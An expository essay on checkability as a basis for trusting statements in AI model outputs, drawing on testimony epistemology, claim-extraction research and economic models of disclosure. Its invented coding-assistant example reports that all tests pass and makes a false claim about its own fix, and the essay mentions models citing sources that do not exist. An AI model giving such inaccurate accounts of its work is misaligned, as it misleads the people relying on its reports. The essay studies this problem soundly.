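# Checkability as a criterion for trusting statements in AI model outputs

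## What the rule says and what it rests on

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to a question or an instruction. Some statements in its answers concern something outside the answer that a reader could look at, such as a paper, a web page, a file, the log of a program's run or a proof. For other statements, the reader has only the model's word. One proposed rule is to trust a statement more if something outside the answer could show it to be true or false, and less if it rests on the model's word alone.

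The rule is comparative. It doesn't fix how much trust either kind deserves, and a reader can follow it while doubting both.

Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant why a customer database puts some birthdays in the wrong century, and gets this answer (invented for the purpose, cited paper included):

> The program misreads two-digit years, a common fault that Marsh and Oduya describe in their 2019 paper on old customer records. I corrected the rule in dates.py and ran the test suite, and all 212 tests pass. I chose this over a full rewrite because I was worried about breaking other parts of the program.

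The paper, the file and the log of the test run are artifacts, meaning things outside the answer that a reader can inspect. The citation and the file name are pointers, meaning words that name an artifact. The first two sentences make checkable statements, because the programmer can look for the paper and read it, open the file, and run the tests again. The third is an own-state statement, one that a model makes about its confidence, reasons, feelings or other internal condition. The programmer could find out whether a rewrite would have been risky, but dates.py contains no record of whether the model was worried. Under the rule, the programmer should therefore rely more on the citation and the test report than on the account of the worry, even before inspecting any artifact.

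### How the text comes about

The core of a language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers in it. *In Large Language Models We Trust?*, in Communications of the ACM, describes how the network takes the text so far and outputs a highly probable next word. The software adds that word to the text and runs the network again. The model produced all three sentences of the assistant's answer this way, one word (strictly, one piece of a word) at a time.

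Many current systems can also search the web, open files and run programs. The software adds the results to the text that the network continues. The sentence "All 212 tests pass" may follow a real log of 212 passes or no log at all, and it reads the same in both cases. *The Polite Liar* (2025) gives the everyday example of a system that says "Your package arrives Tuesday" without access to tracking data. One can call that sentence unjustified without deciding whether the system has beliefs or intentions.

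Training sets the adjustable numbers. Developers first fit the network to an enormous body of text, so that it predicts what comes next, and then to a much smaller set of example dialogues. After that, a person or a program gives the model's answers a score, called a reward, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The later stages can change a model's statements about itself. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) found that the stock formula in which models deny having a mind was almost absent from the first body of text but frequent in the example dialogues.

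Training rewards a model according to a score, which is a proxy for what the developers wanted. A forum essay, *Is hallucination really why AI cannot be trusted?*, repeats an example from Kalai and colleagues (2025) in which a right answer scores 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0. A guess with probability *p* of being right then earns *p* points on average, so guessing beats "I don't know" for any *p* above zero. If a wrong answer loses a point instead, the guess earns *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, on average, and beats "I don't know" only when *p* is above one half. The same model would learn different habits about when to state an answer under the two schemes.

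### Believing what one cannot establish

People had to decide whom to believe long before AI models existed. Most of what people know about history, medicine or last night's match comes from what others have told them, which philosophers call testimony. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes two main camps. Reductionists hold that a hearer needs positive reasons, drawn from something other than more testimony, to think the speaker reliable. Non-reductionists hold that a hearer has a presumptive right to believe the speaker unless there is reason to doubt. Both views have trouble with some cases, since reductionism seems to rule out small children learning from their parents, and non-reductionism seems to allow believing an anonymous blogger.

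The two camps differ less over a model's answers than they seem to, because reasons to doubt those answers are easy to find. In *Experts*, Alvin Goldman (2001) imagines a listener sitting in a parked car with closed eyes while somebody nearby calls out the make and colour of each passing car. The listener is entitled to believe the speaker until opening their eyes and seeing that the speaker is blindfolded. Similarly, on either theory, a programmer who learns that a coding assistant had no means of running programs is no longer entitled to believe its statement that "All 212 tests pass."

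David Hume, the classic reductionist, held in *Of Miracles* (1748) that a wise man "proportions his belief to the evidence", including belief in testimony. In his view, people believe witnesses because they have found that reports usually match the facts, and where experience of some kind of report is mixed, belief in it should be mixed too. Experience has also taught, he says, that witnesses have tolerable memories, incline to the truth, and feel shame when caught in a falsehood. The remark about shame already contains part of the case for checkability. For full assurance, Hume also requires witnesses who have a great deal to lose and who report events so public that a lie could not escape detection.

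Hume's advice assumes that the hearer can compare reports with facts often enough to learn something, which is frequently impossible among specialists. John Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) describes a physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and the group that analysed a third of it spent about 60 more. The whole effort isolated 47 events of the kind the team was looking for, and many of the authors would not know how a given number in their own article was produced. Hardwig argues that belief can still be rational here because one person, B, can have good reasons to believe that another, A, has good reasons to believe something. B's reasons are about A and show that A has done the necessary inquiry. A chain of such reasons is sound only if it ends with someone who holds the actual evidence.

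The rule therefore can't sensibly mean "believe only what you have checked". Hardwig argues that anyone who tried to live like that would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs than a person who defers to experts. An artifact is also very often more testimony. Hardwig points out that most footnotes citing references are appeals to authority. If the programmer finds and reads the Marsh and Oduya paper, the programmer now relies on Marsh and Oduya. That is still a gain, provided they looked at old customer records, because the chain of testimony then ends with people who had the evidence.

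Goldman asks how a novice can choose between two self-described experts who disagree. He lists five sources of evidence: their arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials and ratings, signs of interest or bias, and track records. He treats a quick, smooth manner of reply as a weak sign at best, because coaching can produce it. It is an even weaker sign in language models, because the first stage of training makes them fluent even on subjects where their answers are wrong.

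On agreement Goldman has a small proof that carries over directly. Let H be a statement, and let X and Y be two sources that both affirm it. X's word alone should move a hearer according to the ratio

P(X affirms H | H is true) / P(X affirms H | H is false).

Y's agreement multiplies this by a second ratio,

P(Y affirms H | X affirms H, H is true) / P(Y affirms H | X affirms H, H is false).

If Y repeats X whether or not H is true, the second ratio is 1 and Y adds nothing. Suppose X is four times as likely to affirm H when H is true as when it is false. A source that only repeats X leaves that factor at 4, while an equally good and fully independent source raises it to 16. An artifact therefore helps to the extent that it could have differed from the answer. Communications of the ACM warns that the web pages a reader would use to confirm a model's statement may have been in its training data.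 A second model trained on the same pages may also add almost nothing, as may a web page copied from a model's answer.

Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best source of evidence, because a novice can sometimes judge a statement later that they couldn't judge when it was made. Only a specialist can now say whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but on that day anyone there will know. Someone whose difficult statements keep turning out right evidently knows something about the subject. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) is more pessimistic. It accepts that assessing the speakers looks more promising than settling the disputed issue oneself, but doubts that novices will reliably reach better-justified judgments that way. A checkable statement can reduce this problem by narrowing the issue to something a novice can settle. Even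 if the programmer knows nothing about date formats, they can still count 212 passes in a log.

### Whether a model can give its word

Some philosophers think that focusing on evidence misses what is special about being told something. Richard Moran, in *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005), argues that when a speaker tells someone something, the speaker openly takes responsibility for its truth, and that this gives the hearer a different kind of reason to believe it than ordinary evidence does. An explainer in The Conversation contrasts trust with reliance. Someone whose tulips die may feel betrayed if a friend had promised to water them, but can only be disappointed if an automatic sprinkler failed.

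Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI assertion* that only something that can be sanctioned by those it deals with can make assertions, and that language models fail this condition even after training for correctness. In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) go further, arguing that a machine cannot stand behind its words, so its outputs justify belief only where a person vouches for them. They compare these outputs to those of a parrot that reliably squawks "That is red" in front of red things.

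The parrot is a good example, but it partly undermines the conclusion. Sparrow and Flenady accept that a person may infer from the squawk that something red is nearby, as one might from a light sensor, and that long observation by a person of sound judgment can be enough for vouching. The output then does bear on what to believe, though the machine is not answerable for it. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) likewise denies that present models assert but allows that they can transmit knowledge in another way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports a standard objection to the assurance view. An eavesdropper who overhears a friend's remark receives no assurance, yet seems to have just as good grounds for believing it as the person the friend was talking to. Readers of a model's answer are at worst in the eavesdropper's position. They can rely on the answer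 as far as the model's record and their own checks allow, and "trust" in the rule need mean no more than that.

The missing assurance can't justify the rule, though, because it is missing from the test report as much as from the remark about worry. It lowers trust in both without changing which ranks higher. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) makes the related argument that people who treat a model's outputs as assertions on other subjects cannot coherently exempt its statements about inner states from the usual procedures of evaluation. This requires equal treatment, not high credence. The rule is consistent with it if statements about inner states rank lower because there is so little evidence to evaluate them with, rather than because of their subject.

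### Two reasons for the rule

The test report differs from the worry because the programmer can check it against the log. That check settles whether the report is true, whatever produced it, so the programmer needs no theory of the model's motives or competence. This is one reason for the rule, and it concerns the reader. The other, which comes from Hume, concerns the speaker, who has less reason to say something false if they can be caught. Hardwig combines the two reasons in a remark about scientists among their peers. He writes that bias and bad faith matter less there because "they will be found out" and because peers can test an argument's merits for themselves.

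The two reasons for trusting a checkable statement are better kept apart, since they call for different things. The first, that the statement can be checked, helps only when somebody checks it. A programmer who never compares a test report with the log must rely on the second, the hope that a claim so easy to refute would not be there if it were false. With a human colleague that hope is often reasonable, because a colleague who invents a test run risks their reputation and perhaps their job. A model has no reputation at work to lose, although the company that sells it does. For a model, the nearest thing to the shame Hume described is reward. False reports should have become rarer if scorers compared test reports with logs during training and marked down the false ones, but there is no reason to expect that if they judged only how convincing a report looked. The second reason therefore depends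 on training that the reader usually cannot see, and on conditions that may fail, as they evidently did wherever a model cites a source that does not exist.

### Checkable, checked and true

A statement is checkable if some artifact could show it to be true or false without reliance on the model's word, and it is checked once somebody has compared it with that artifact. Citations make the two easy to confuse, because an answer full of them looks as if someone has already done the comparing. The citation in the programmer's answer establishes only where to look.

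Whether a statement can be checked depends on who is checking and what it would take, as Goldman's eclipse example shows. The programmer can rerun the tests in a minute, but a manager who receives the same answer by email, with no access to the code, cannot. The paper may be behind a paywall or in a language the programmer doesn't read. Hardwig admits that he could get the books that support relativity but would lack the mathematics to follow them. He quotes Michael Polanyi and Harry Prosch, who say that a layman let loose in an observatory would probably break the instruments, and that if he got a result that contradicted science, he could rightly assume the mistake was his own. The phrase "checkable in principle" covers all these cases but helps with few of them. For the first reason, this reader must be able to check without spending more time, effort or money than the check is worth.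 For the second, it may be enough that somebody could check, if the people who scored the model's answers were among those who could.

Checkability is also separate from truth. "All 212 tests pass" would be just as checkable if nine of them had failed. The remark about worry might be accurate, though no file or log can settle it. Even checking a statement can leave the reader mistaken, because the artifact can be wrong or can establish less than the reader assumes. The programmer may rerun the suite, see 212 passes, and later find birthdays in the wrong century because none of the tests contained a two-digit year.

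## Sorting the statements in an answer by what would settle them

A reader has to split an answer into separate statements before applying the rule, because one sentence often makes several statements that need different checks. For each statement, the reader asks what artifact would settle it, who can get that artifact, and how much time, money or skill that would take.

Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) point out in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* that splitting an answer into statements has no natural end. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" gives one statement about each state, but a reader could keep splitting until reaching "California exists". Splitting can sensibly stop once a single artifact could settle each statement. California's law settles the statement about California, so splitting that statement further gains nothing.

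Splitting can also remove details needed to check a statement. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) uses the example of a sentence that puts France's population at 64.5 million as of 2026, not counting the overseas departments. If the sentence were shortened to "France has a population of 64.5 million", it would be marked wrong against a source that counts those departments, although the original was right. Each piece therefore has to keep its dates, places and conditions.

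A reader can have the model draw up the list. *The account is not the artifact*, an unsigned online lesson, offers a prompt that has the model list every claim in a piece of work next to the one artifact that would confirm it, and mark the claims that rest only on the model's own earlier reasoning. This saves time, but the list is also a model output, so the reader still has to check it against the answer for missing claims.

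### Six classes of statement

Proofs, calculations and code are the easiest to sort, because the reader can follow the proof, redo the sum or run the program. Statements that cite an outside source, such as a paper, a web page or a statute, take more work. The reader has to find the source and check whether it says what the answer attributes to it.

A reader may be able to check a model's reports of its own actions, such as "I ran the tests" or "I searched the archive", against a log. If the software kept no log, or the reader can't open it, the reader has only the model's report.

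Forecasts have nothing to be checked against yet, and published schemes disagree about how to classify them. *Identifying Appropriate Support for Propositions in Online User Comments* (Park and Cardie, 2014) classes most of them as unverifiable, with an exception for cases like a shop's Sunday opening, where the shop's policy already serves as evidence. The criteria in *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) reject bare speculation about the future but accept "if X were to happen, then Y would". The guidelines in *Claim Check-Worthiness Detection* (2024) count any verifiable prediction as a factual claim. Much of this disagreement goes away once the reader writes down a date. A forecast that names a deadline and a measurable outcome can be checked only once the deadline arrives. It is therefore useless for deciding whether to believe this answer, but it is good material for a track record.

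No single piece of evidence settles a synthesis or a value judgment. Someone who reads every study behind "the evidence favours smaller classes" may still weigh the studies differently. A value judgment also depends on a standard, and stating that standard sometimes puts the statement in a different category. Park and Cardie treat "food allergies are rare" as verifiable because it is clearly about the share of people affected and leaves out only the threshold for "rare".

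The last class is own-state statements. Many sentences only appear to belong to it. Park and Cardie put "I believe peanuts do not kill people" in the same class as "Peanuts do not kill people", because adding "I believe" doesn't change the evidence that bears on the claim. Likewise, when a model writes that it is fairly sure a file is unused, only its confidence is an own state, and a search of the code can settle whether the file is unused.

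### Ten statements sorted

Suppose the coding assistant from the earlier example adds this in December 2026 (also invented):

> Of the table's 48,200 rows, 1,205 (2.5 percent) hold a two-digit year. Marsh and Oduya found that such rows mostly date from before 1995. I ran the new rule on all 1,205 rows. It never produces a birth year in the future. I searched for reports of the same fault in this database software, and there are none. Complaints about birthdays will fall by half before June. Correcting the rule was safer than rewriting the module. I made the rule read 00 to 29 as 2000 to 2029 because Marsh and Oduya recommend it. I was reluctant to touch a second file.

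| | Statement | What would settle it | Who can reach it, and the cost | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,205 of 48,200 rows hold a two-digit year | A count in the customer table | The programmer, with one query | Calculation or code |
| 2 | That is 2.5 percent | The division | Anyone, in seconds | Calculation or code |
| 3 | Marsh and Oduya found that such rows mostly date from before 1995 | Their paper | Anyone who can get a copy; perhaps half an hour | Outside source |
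| 4 | The assistant ran the rule on all 1,205 rows | The log of the run | The programmer, in minutes, if a log exists | Report of work done |
| 5 | The rule never produces a future birth year | Its output for the 100 possible two-digit years | The programmer, in a minute | Calculation or code |
| 6 | The assistant searched for reports of the fault, and there are none | The log, for the search; for the absence, nothing short of every report ever written | The programmer, for the log; nobody, for the rest | Hard case: report of work done and outside sources |
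| 7 | Complaints will fall by half before June | The complaints record, once someone fixes a starting month | The company's staff, in June | Forecast |
| 8 | Correcting the rule was safer than rewriting the module | No single artifact | Depends on what "safer" means | Value judgment |
| 9 | The rule reads 00 to 29 as 2000 to 2029 because Marsh and Oduya recommend it | The file, for the rule; the paper, for the recommendation; nothing known, for "because" | The programmer, for the file; anyone with a copy, for the paper | Hard case: code, outside source and own state |
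| 10 | The assistant was reluctant to touch a second file | Nothing known | Nobody | Own state |

The sentence about 00 to 29 is the more likely of the two hard cases to mislead. The programmer can check the rule in the file and the recommendation in the paper, and may find both as described. The recommendation could still have played no part in the assistant's choice, but someone who has just confirmed the rest of the sentence will be tempted to believe without evidence that it did.

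Careful people sort such statements differently. Park and Cardie's two coders reached an agreement of 0.73 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. They often disagreed about sentences like "Airlines have to provide compensation for both fees and lost bags", which could be a statement of law or a wish. Metropolitansky and Larson had three annotators mark which sentences in chatbot answers contained a factual claim. Agreement, on a similar scale, was 0.44 in the first practice round and rose to 0.72 after the annotators discussed their disagreements. A reader who can't decide between two classes can usually write down both, as the table does, and see what each would require.

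### How programs split answers

Researchers who measure the accuracy of long answers have automated much of this procedure. *FActScore* (2023) breaks a text into "atomic facts", short statements with one piece of information each, and reports the share that a chosen source supports. Later methods followed its approach. A model can raise its score by saying less. The method suits biographies, where nearly every sentence states a fact, but in other kinds of text it also extracts jokes, advice and opinions as if they were facts.

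*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) introduced a method that extracts only verifiable claims. Each claim must describe one event or state, with the time, place or other details that identify it, and the method uses neighbouring sentences to determine what "he" or "the company" refers to. Three raters compared its lists of claims with those of SAFE, an earlier method based on *FActScore*. SAFE had produced items such as "3.2 is a number", and the raters preferred its list in only 26 of 360 comparisons. VeriScore is still in use, for example in *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which runs it with GPT-5.

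Metropolitansky and Larson's method, Claimify, works in three steps. A model first drops whatever nobody could verify. It then uses the context to resolve ambiguous phrases. If it can't resolve one, it sets aside the whole sentence, including any clear parts. Finally, it splits what remains into claims.

The researchers tested several methods on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot. Claimify's claims covered 87.6 percent of the checkable pieces of information, and VeriScore's covered 56.1 percent. A reader who checked everything on VeriScore's list would have missed more than two fifths of the checkable content without knowing it. A third method, DnD, covered 92.2 percent but also included about four fifths of the uncheckable pieces. GPT-4o did both the extracting and the scoring, which is a weakness, but the researchers reviewed a sample of 80 sentences by hand and agreed with 97 percent of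 the coverage labels.

Lost context is the other common fault. Sometimes it is obvious, as with "Employees have 52 days to accept", which *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) lists among its examples of unverifiable sentences. A reader could check that sentence if they knew which employees and which offer it referred to. The fault is worse when the statement still looks complete. *VeriFact* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an answer saying that gold could fall by 20 to 50 percent or more if demand for gold jewellery disappeared. SAFE extracted the claim about the fall but left out the condition. Four annotators reviewed 451 facts that SAFE had extracted and judged 12.7 percent incomplete, about half of them because a condition was missing.

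Metropolitansky and Larson measured the effect of missing context by adding it back to each claim, searching for evidence on both versions and comparing the verdicts. The verdict changed for between 11.5 and 13.5 percent of claims, depending on the method and the search engine. VeriFact reports that 24.9 percent of verdicts changed after repair, but it used a selection of answers in which such faults were frequent. The repairs sharply reduced the number of supported facts in its data, so lost context had made the answers look more accurate than they were.

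Recent results are better on easy material. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) checked by hand 410 claims extracted from 15 answers full of plain facts about people, science and geography. One claim misstated the answer, 13 made no sense out of context, and three that should have been extracted were missing. Messier text is harder. *Inductive Claims Extraction at Scale* (2026) reports a full or partial match for only 190 of the 338 claims that people had identified in a sample of tweets about a US election.

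A splitter may also change the claims it extracts. Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, gave a small model 176 biographies, each with one year deliberately altered, and asked for a list of claims. When the instructions invited the model to correct mistakes, 4.3 percent of its claims contradicted the text in favour of what the model remembered. The figure fell to 2.3 percent when Yen kept the invitation but changed how the model chose its words, and was at most 0.5 percent under the other instructions. A reader could check a corrected claim, find it true and credit an answer that was wrong. An easy remedy is to tell the model to list what the text states and correct nothing.

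Splitting doesn't always improve the verdict either. In tests by Liu, Thoma and Rettinger on short claims with the evidence supplied, a strong model did best when it judged each claim whole. It scored 86.2 out of 100 on F1, which balances false alarms against misses, compared with 85.9 after splitting by their method and 81.1 after splitting by an older one. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) helps explain when splitting helps. On one dataset, splitting improved verdicts when each piece came with its own evidence, but made almost no difference when every piece got the same evidence as the whole claim. On another, pieces without their own evidence made the verdicts clearly worse.

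That supports asking for an artifact for each piece of a sentence, but leaving a short sentence whole when one artifact covers it. Rereading the whole sentence at the end is also worthwhile, because context or a missing condition can defeat evidence that supports a claim locally. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) has a label for such evidence, and its method scores the evidence again against the full claim to catch these cases.

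### Statements that a check can refute but not confirm

The assistant's statement that its rule "never produces a birth year in the future" is false, and the programmer can show this with one input. The rule converts 00 to 29 into 2000 to 2029, so it turns a customer's recorded birth year of 27 into 2027. None of the 212 passing tests included a two-digit year.

The same is true of any statement of the form "every case has this property". One case without the property refutes it, but confirming it takes either a check of every case or a proof that covers them all. In this example there are only 100 two-digit years, so if the programmer had run them all and found no future date, that would have confirmed the statement. Tests can't confirm a statement like "The program handles every customer record correctly", because nobody can try every possible record.

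A single study that found X refutes the statement "no study has found X", but an empty search doesn't prove it. The reader can ask instead for a narrower statement that covers only what the assistant could have known, such as "a search of these two databases on 4 December with these terms returned nothing". Anyone with access to the databases can check that by repeating the search.

The difficulty is reversed for statements that something exists or happened. One good source confirms them, but failing to find one usually proves little. When Song and colleagues had annotators compare 320 claims with Google results, the results supported 176 claims (55 percent) and contradicted only nine. The other 135 stayed open, most of them because the results didn't mention some part of the claim or didn't connect its parts. Few web pages deny a detail that nobody else has asserted. How much a lack of mentions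 should count against a claim depends on whether the pages searched would have mentioned it if it were true.

### Whether two classes would be enough

The rule depends on whether the reader can get at an artifact that would settle the statement. People often state it as a contrast between artifacts and the model's own states, which is too coarse for the assistant's paragraph because statements about those states are only one kind that lacks an artifact. No artifact today settles the forecast about complaints or the judgment about safety, although both are about the world. The report of a run on 1,205 rows is about the model, and a log may settle it.

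Even that line is hard to place. In *Towards Automated Factchecking*, Konstantinovskiy, Price and colleagues (2018) worked with the British charity Full Fact on seven classes for sentences from political television. *An Annotation Scheme for Factuality and its Application to Parliamentary Proceedings* (2025) still uses these classes. The 2018 paper excludes "I woke up at 7am today" as uncheckable because evidence for it isn't readily available. Park and Cardie, who sorted public comments on proposed US regulations, class "They flew me to NY in February" as verifiable. They make evidence optional for such statements because the writer may want to keep the documents private or be unable to supply them. Both teams would presumably agree that a record could settle either sentence, but they differ over how hard that record may be to get.

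A scale that ranks statements by the effort needed to check them could replace the line, and it works well for much of the table. Checking the division takes seconds, the paper takes perhaps half an hour, and the forecast requires a wait until June, though the effort differs from reader to reader. But each statement needs two estimates, one for the effort of showing that it is true and one for the effort of showing that it is false. A single lucky search could refute "there are no reports of this fault", but no amount of searching would confirm it.

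The scale doesn't fit the last two classes. No amount of effort will settle whether correcting the rule was "safer" until somebody defines "safer". For "I was reluctant to touch a second file", nobody has agreed what measurement of the model would count as finding reluctance. Rating that statement "very hard to check" would suggest that enough effort is sure to settle it.

So the costs can't replace the classes, because readers need the class to choose a kind of check and the two costs to decide which checks to attempt and in what order. A programmer with ten minutes would start with the hundred two-digit years, which take a minute to check and reveal the fault.

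## How much trust a checkable statement earns before anyone checks it

A programmer who spends ten minutes checking the assistant's paragraph leaves most of its statements unchecked and still has to decide how much to rely on them. The assistant cites Marsh and Oduya for one of these, the statement that rows with two-digit years mostly date from before 1995. Until someone looks for the paper, the citation is evidence for the statement only if true statements come with citations more often than false ones do.

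### What a pointer is worth

The ratio that Goldman applies to a speaker's word, which comes from Bayes' rule, gives the size of the effect here too. It multiplies the odds, meaning the probability that a statement is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after seeing the pointer = odds before × P(pointer | true) / P(pointer | false).

Suppose that 80 percent of an assistant's statements are true, and that 90 percent of the true ones and 60 percent of the false ones come with a pointer (all invented figures). Out of 1,000 statements, 720 true ones and 120 false ones have pointers, so a statement with a pointer has a probability of 720/840, or about 0.86, of being true. The pointer raises the odds that a statement is true from 4:1 to 6:1, a factor of 0.9/0.6, or 1.5.

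In this example, a pointer raises the probability that a statement is true only from 0.80 to 0.86. A missing pointer has a larger effect, lowering the probability to 0.50, because 80 of the statements without one are true and 80 are false. This comparison applies only to statements that would normally have a pointer, so it excludes ones like "That is 2.5 percent," which need no citation.

Now suppose the programmer makes a check that passes 98 percent of the true statements with pointers and 20 percent of the false ones. Passing multiplies the odds by 0.98/0.20, or 4.9, which raises them from 6 to 1 to 29.4 to 1, a probability of about 0.97. Failing multiplies the original odds by 0.02/0.80, or 0.025, which lowers the probability to about 0.13. Most of what the programmer can learn from a citation therefore comes from checking it.

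The real ratio for a given assistant may be well below 1.5, because many systems cite something almost every time. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) describes a test in which six models answered questions about the news and were told to cite whatever they consulted. GPT-5 gave at least one web address in 97.8 percent of its answers and Gemini 3 Flash in 98.3 percent, while Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest rate, 84.7 percent. If 80 percent of an assistant's statements were true and 97.8 percent had pointers, the probability that a statement with a pointer was true would be at most 0.82 (0.80 divided by 0.978).

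Telling a model to cite a source for everything makes its statements easier to check, but it also makes a citation less informative to readers who don't check.

A reader can estimate how likely a cited statement is to be true without knowing the two rates separately. If they check 50 randomly chosen cited statements from the same assistant, on similar subjects, and find that 43 are true, their estimate is 0.86. This is a track record in Goldman's sense, and it goes out of date when the company changes the model.

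### When the risk of getting caught deters a falsehood

One thing that could hold down the number of false statements with pointers is the risk of getting caught. Let g be what a speaker gains from a falsehood that nobody detects, L what the speaker loses if somebody does detect it, and q the chance that somebody checks the statement and catches the error. If leaving the statement out brings nothing, making it brings on average

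(1 − q)g − qL.

This is below zero when

q > g / (g + L).

If the loss is nine times the gain, a chance of detection above one in ten is enough of a deterrent, but if the two are equal, the chance has to be above one half. If the loss is zero, the threshold is 1, so no risk of detection deters anybody.

The chance q is the probability that somebody checks, multiplied by the probability that the check exposes the error. If one reader in ten checks, and checks catch 80 percent of false statements as in the example above, q is 0.08. The loss must then be more than 11.5 times the gain. A human consultant who invents a source might well lose that much if caught.

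A model faces no later penalty for a false statement in its answer. If the programmer learns that Marsh and Oduya never wrote such a paper, an ordinary product still uses the same model weights in the next conversation. Pressure to be accurate has to come from training or from a person who publishes the answer.

In training, g and L are amounts of reward, and q is the share of false statements that the scorers caught. If a scheme deducts as much reward for a caught falsehood as it gives for an undetected one, the scorers would need to catch more than half of the falsehoods to make them rarer. The model may then continue to make fewer false statements when nobody is checking. Whether the current reader checks a statement doesn't affect this, unless the reader's complaint or vote between two answers is used in later training.

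A person who publishes the assistant's answer bears the loss if it is wrong, and can check it first. Suppose the programmer is about to send the paragraph to a manager. In the example, 14 percent of statements with pointers are false and a check catches 80 percent of those, so checking one statement prevents, on average, about 11 percent of the loss a published error would cause the programmer. The check is worth doing if the time and money it takes are worth less than that, ignoring the few true statements that fail it. The manager then has an ordinary reason to trust the paragraph, that a colleague has put their name to it, which someone who asks the same assistant the same question doesn't have.

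### Sellers who can't lie and speakers who can

Economists have found that what a listener should infer from a speaker with a stake in the outcome depends heavily on whether the speaker can lie. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) uses the example of a seller whose boxes hold between 0 and 100 apples. Buyers can't see inside before paying, but they can count the apples afterwards for free. The seller must honor whatever the label states, though the label may be vague or blank.

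The seller does best to label each box with the exact number of apples, even with no competitors or repeat customers. If the label reads "at least six apples", buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. If there is no label, they conclude that the box is empty.

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) proves a more general version, in which a salesman has several pieces of data and may conceal any of them but not misreport them. A salesman can always report everything, so each one gets at least the estimate of quality that a full report would produce. None gets more, because buyers' estimates are right on average, and if some salesmen got more while none got less, the average would be too high. Concealing data doesn't help a salesman because buyers assume the worst about anything withheld.

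Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few facts. In one equilibrium, a pattern in which neither side gains by behaving differently, the salesman reports the most favourable facts and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst one reported. Readers can sensibly treat five supporting citations the same way when a subject has hundreds of studies and the model or its search tool tends to pick the supporting ones.

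Cheap talk, the economists' term for statements that a speaker can make without penalty and nobody can verify, is at the other extreme. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that a speaker whose interests differ from the listener's reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in. In the special cases covered by MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Cheap Talk*, the speaker can reveal everything when the two share the same interests, and conveys nothing useful when their interests are directly opposed.

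A standard worked case shows how much gets lost in between. A fix has a quality somewhere from 0 to 1, each value equally likely, and only the speaker knows it. The listener wants to rate the fix at its true quality, the speaker wants a rating higher by b, and each loses the square of the miss. Suppose the speaker can report "low" for qualities below a boundary a and "high" for those above it. The listener rates the fix at the middle of the range, a/2 or (1 + a)/2. A speaker exactly at the boundary must be indifferent between these, so the rating that this speaker wants, a + b, has to lie halfway between them:

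a + b = (1 + 2a)/4, which gives a = 1/2 − 2b.

With b at 0.1, the boundary is 0.3, and the listener can believe only a report of which side of it the value falls on. Once b reaches 0.25, the boundary disappears and the listener learns nothing.

Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, treats these two theories as the ends of a scale. When lying is costly but possible, nearly every speaker claims somewhat more than the truth, and listeners discount what they hear, so a speaker who told the plain truth would get less credit than they deserved. As the cost of lying grows, speakers exaggerate less.

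On this scale, an unchecked citation in a model's answer is much closer to cheap talk than to a label on a box of apples. Kartik's three sources of lying costs help to show why. The first is a penalty after an occasional check, as in a tax audit, which a model faces only in training. The second is the effort of faking the evidence. Faking a citation takes almost none, since a false title takes no more words than a real one, though faking a log that survives a rerun of the tests is harder. The third is a dislike of lying. Training may produce something that works like it, but a reader can't see how strong it is.

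Other assumptions of the disclosure theory also fail for models. Grossman's buyers know that the seller has counted the apples, but a model may have nothing to disclose. A missing citation could mean that the evidence is bad or that the model never retrieved any, so the reader can't assume the worst as those buyers do. The model also doesn't choose its words to get a better price from this reader, so becoming more sceptical doesn't get the reader a fuller answer unless they ask for one.

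Grossman's treatment of vague claims applies better here. One of his examples, "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", is as hard to verify as the assistant's "safer". Grossman shows that when quality is too hard to verify, a seller can offer a warranty against something easy to observe, such as a breakdown. A company that paid its customers for every fabricated citation they found would be offering such a warranty, and would bear L itself.

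### Liars who avoid checkable details

The "verifiability approach", a theory of lie detection proposed by the psychologists Nahari, Vrij and Fisher, comes close to the rule itself. *Digging Further Into the Speech of Liars* explains that detail makes a liar's story convincing but also gives an investigator something to check. Liars can avoid this problem by supplying details that nobody can check. *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues* contrasts a suspect who says she was alone in her kitchen during a burglary with one who says she was on the number 25 bus.

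*The verifiability approach to deception detection* (Verschuere, Schutte and colleagues, 2021) reports an independent replication in which 34 people stole and copied an exam on a Dutch campus while 38 others went about their usual business. All 72 then wrote an account describing innocent activities during that time, knowing that the reader would consider whether the details could be verified. The truth tellers gave more verifiable details, by about half a standard deviation (d = 0.49), compared with d = 1.14 in the original study. Counting all details, verifiable or not, separated the groups better (d = 0.80), so sorting them by checkability may have added nothing.

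Two meta-analyses found that truth-tellers give modestly more checkable details than liars. *Discriminating deceptive from truthful statements using the verifiability approach* (2021) reports an effect size of 0.49 over 28 comparisons. Palena and Caso (2021), in *The Verifiability Approach*, report 0.42 over 20 comparisons with 1,532 people. Neither found good evidence that liars give more uncheckable details. This research suggests that a shortage of checkable details should lower trust in an answer, but that the presence of uncheckable ones shouldn't count against the rest of it.

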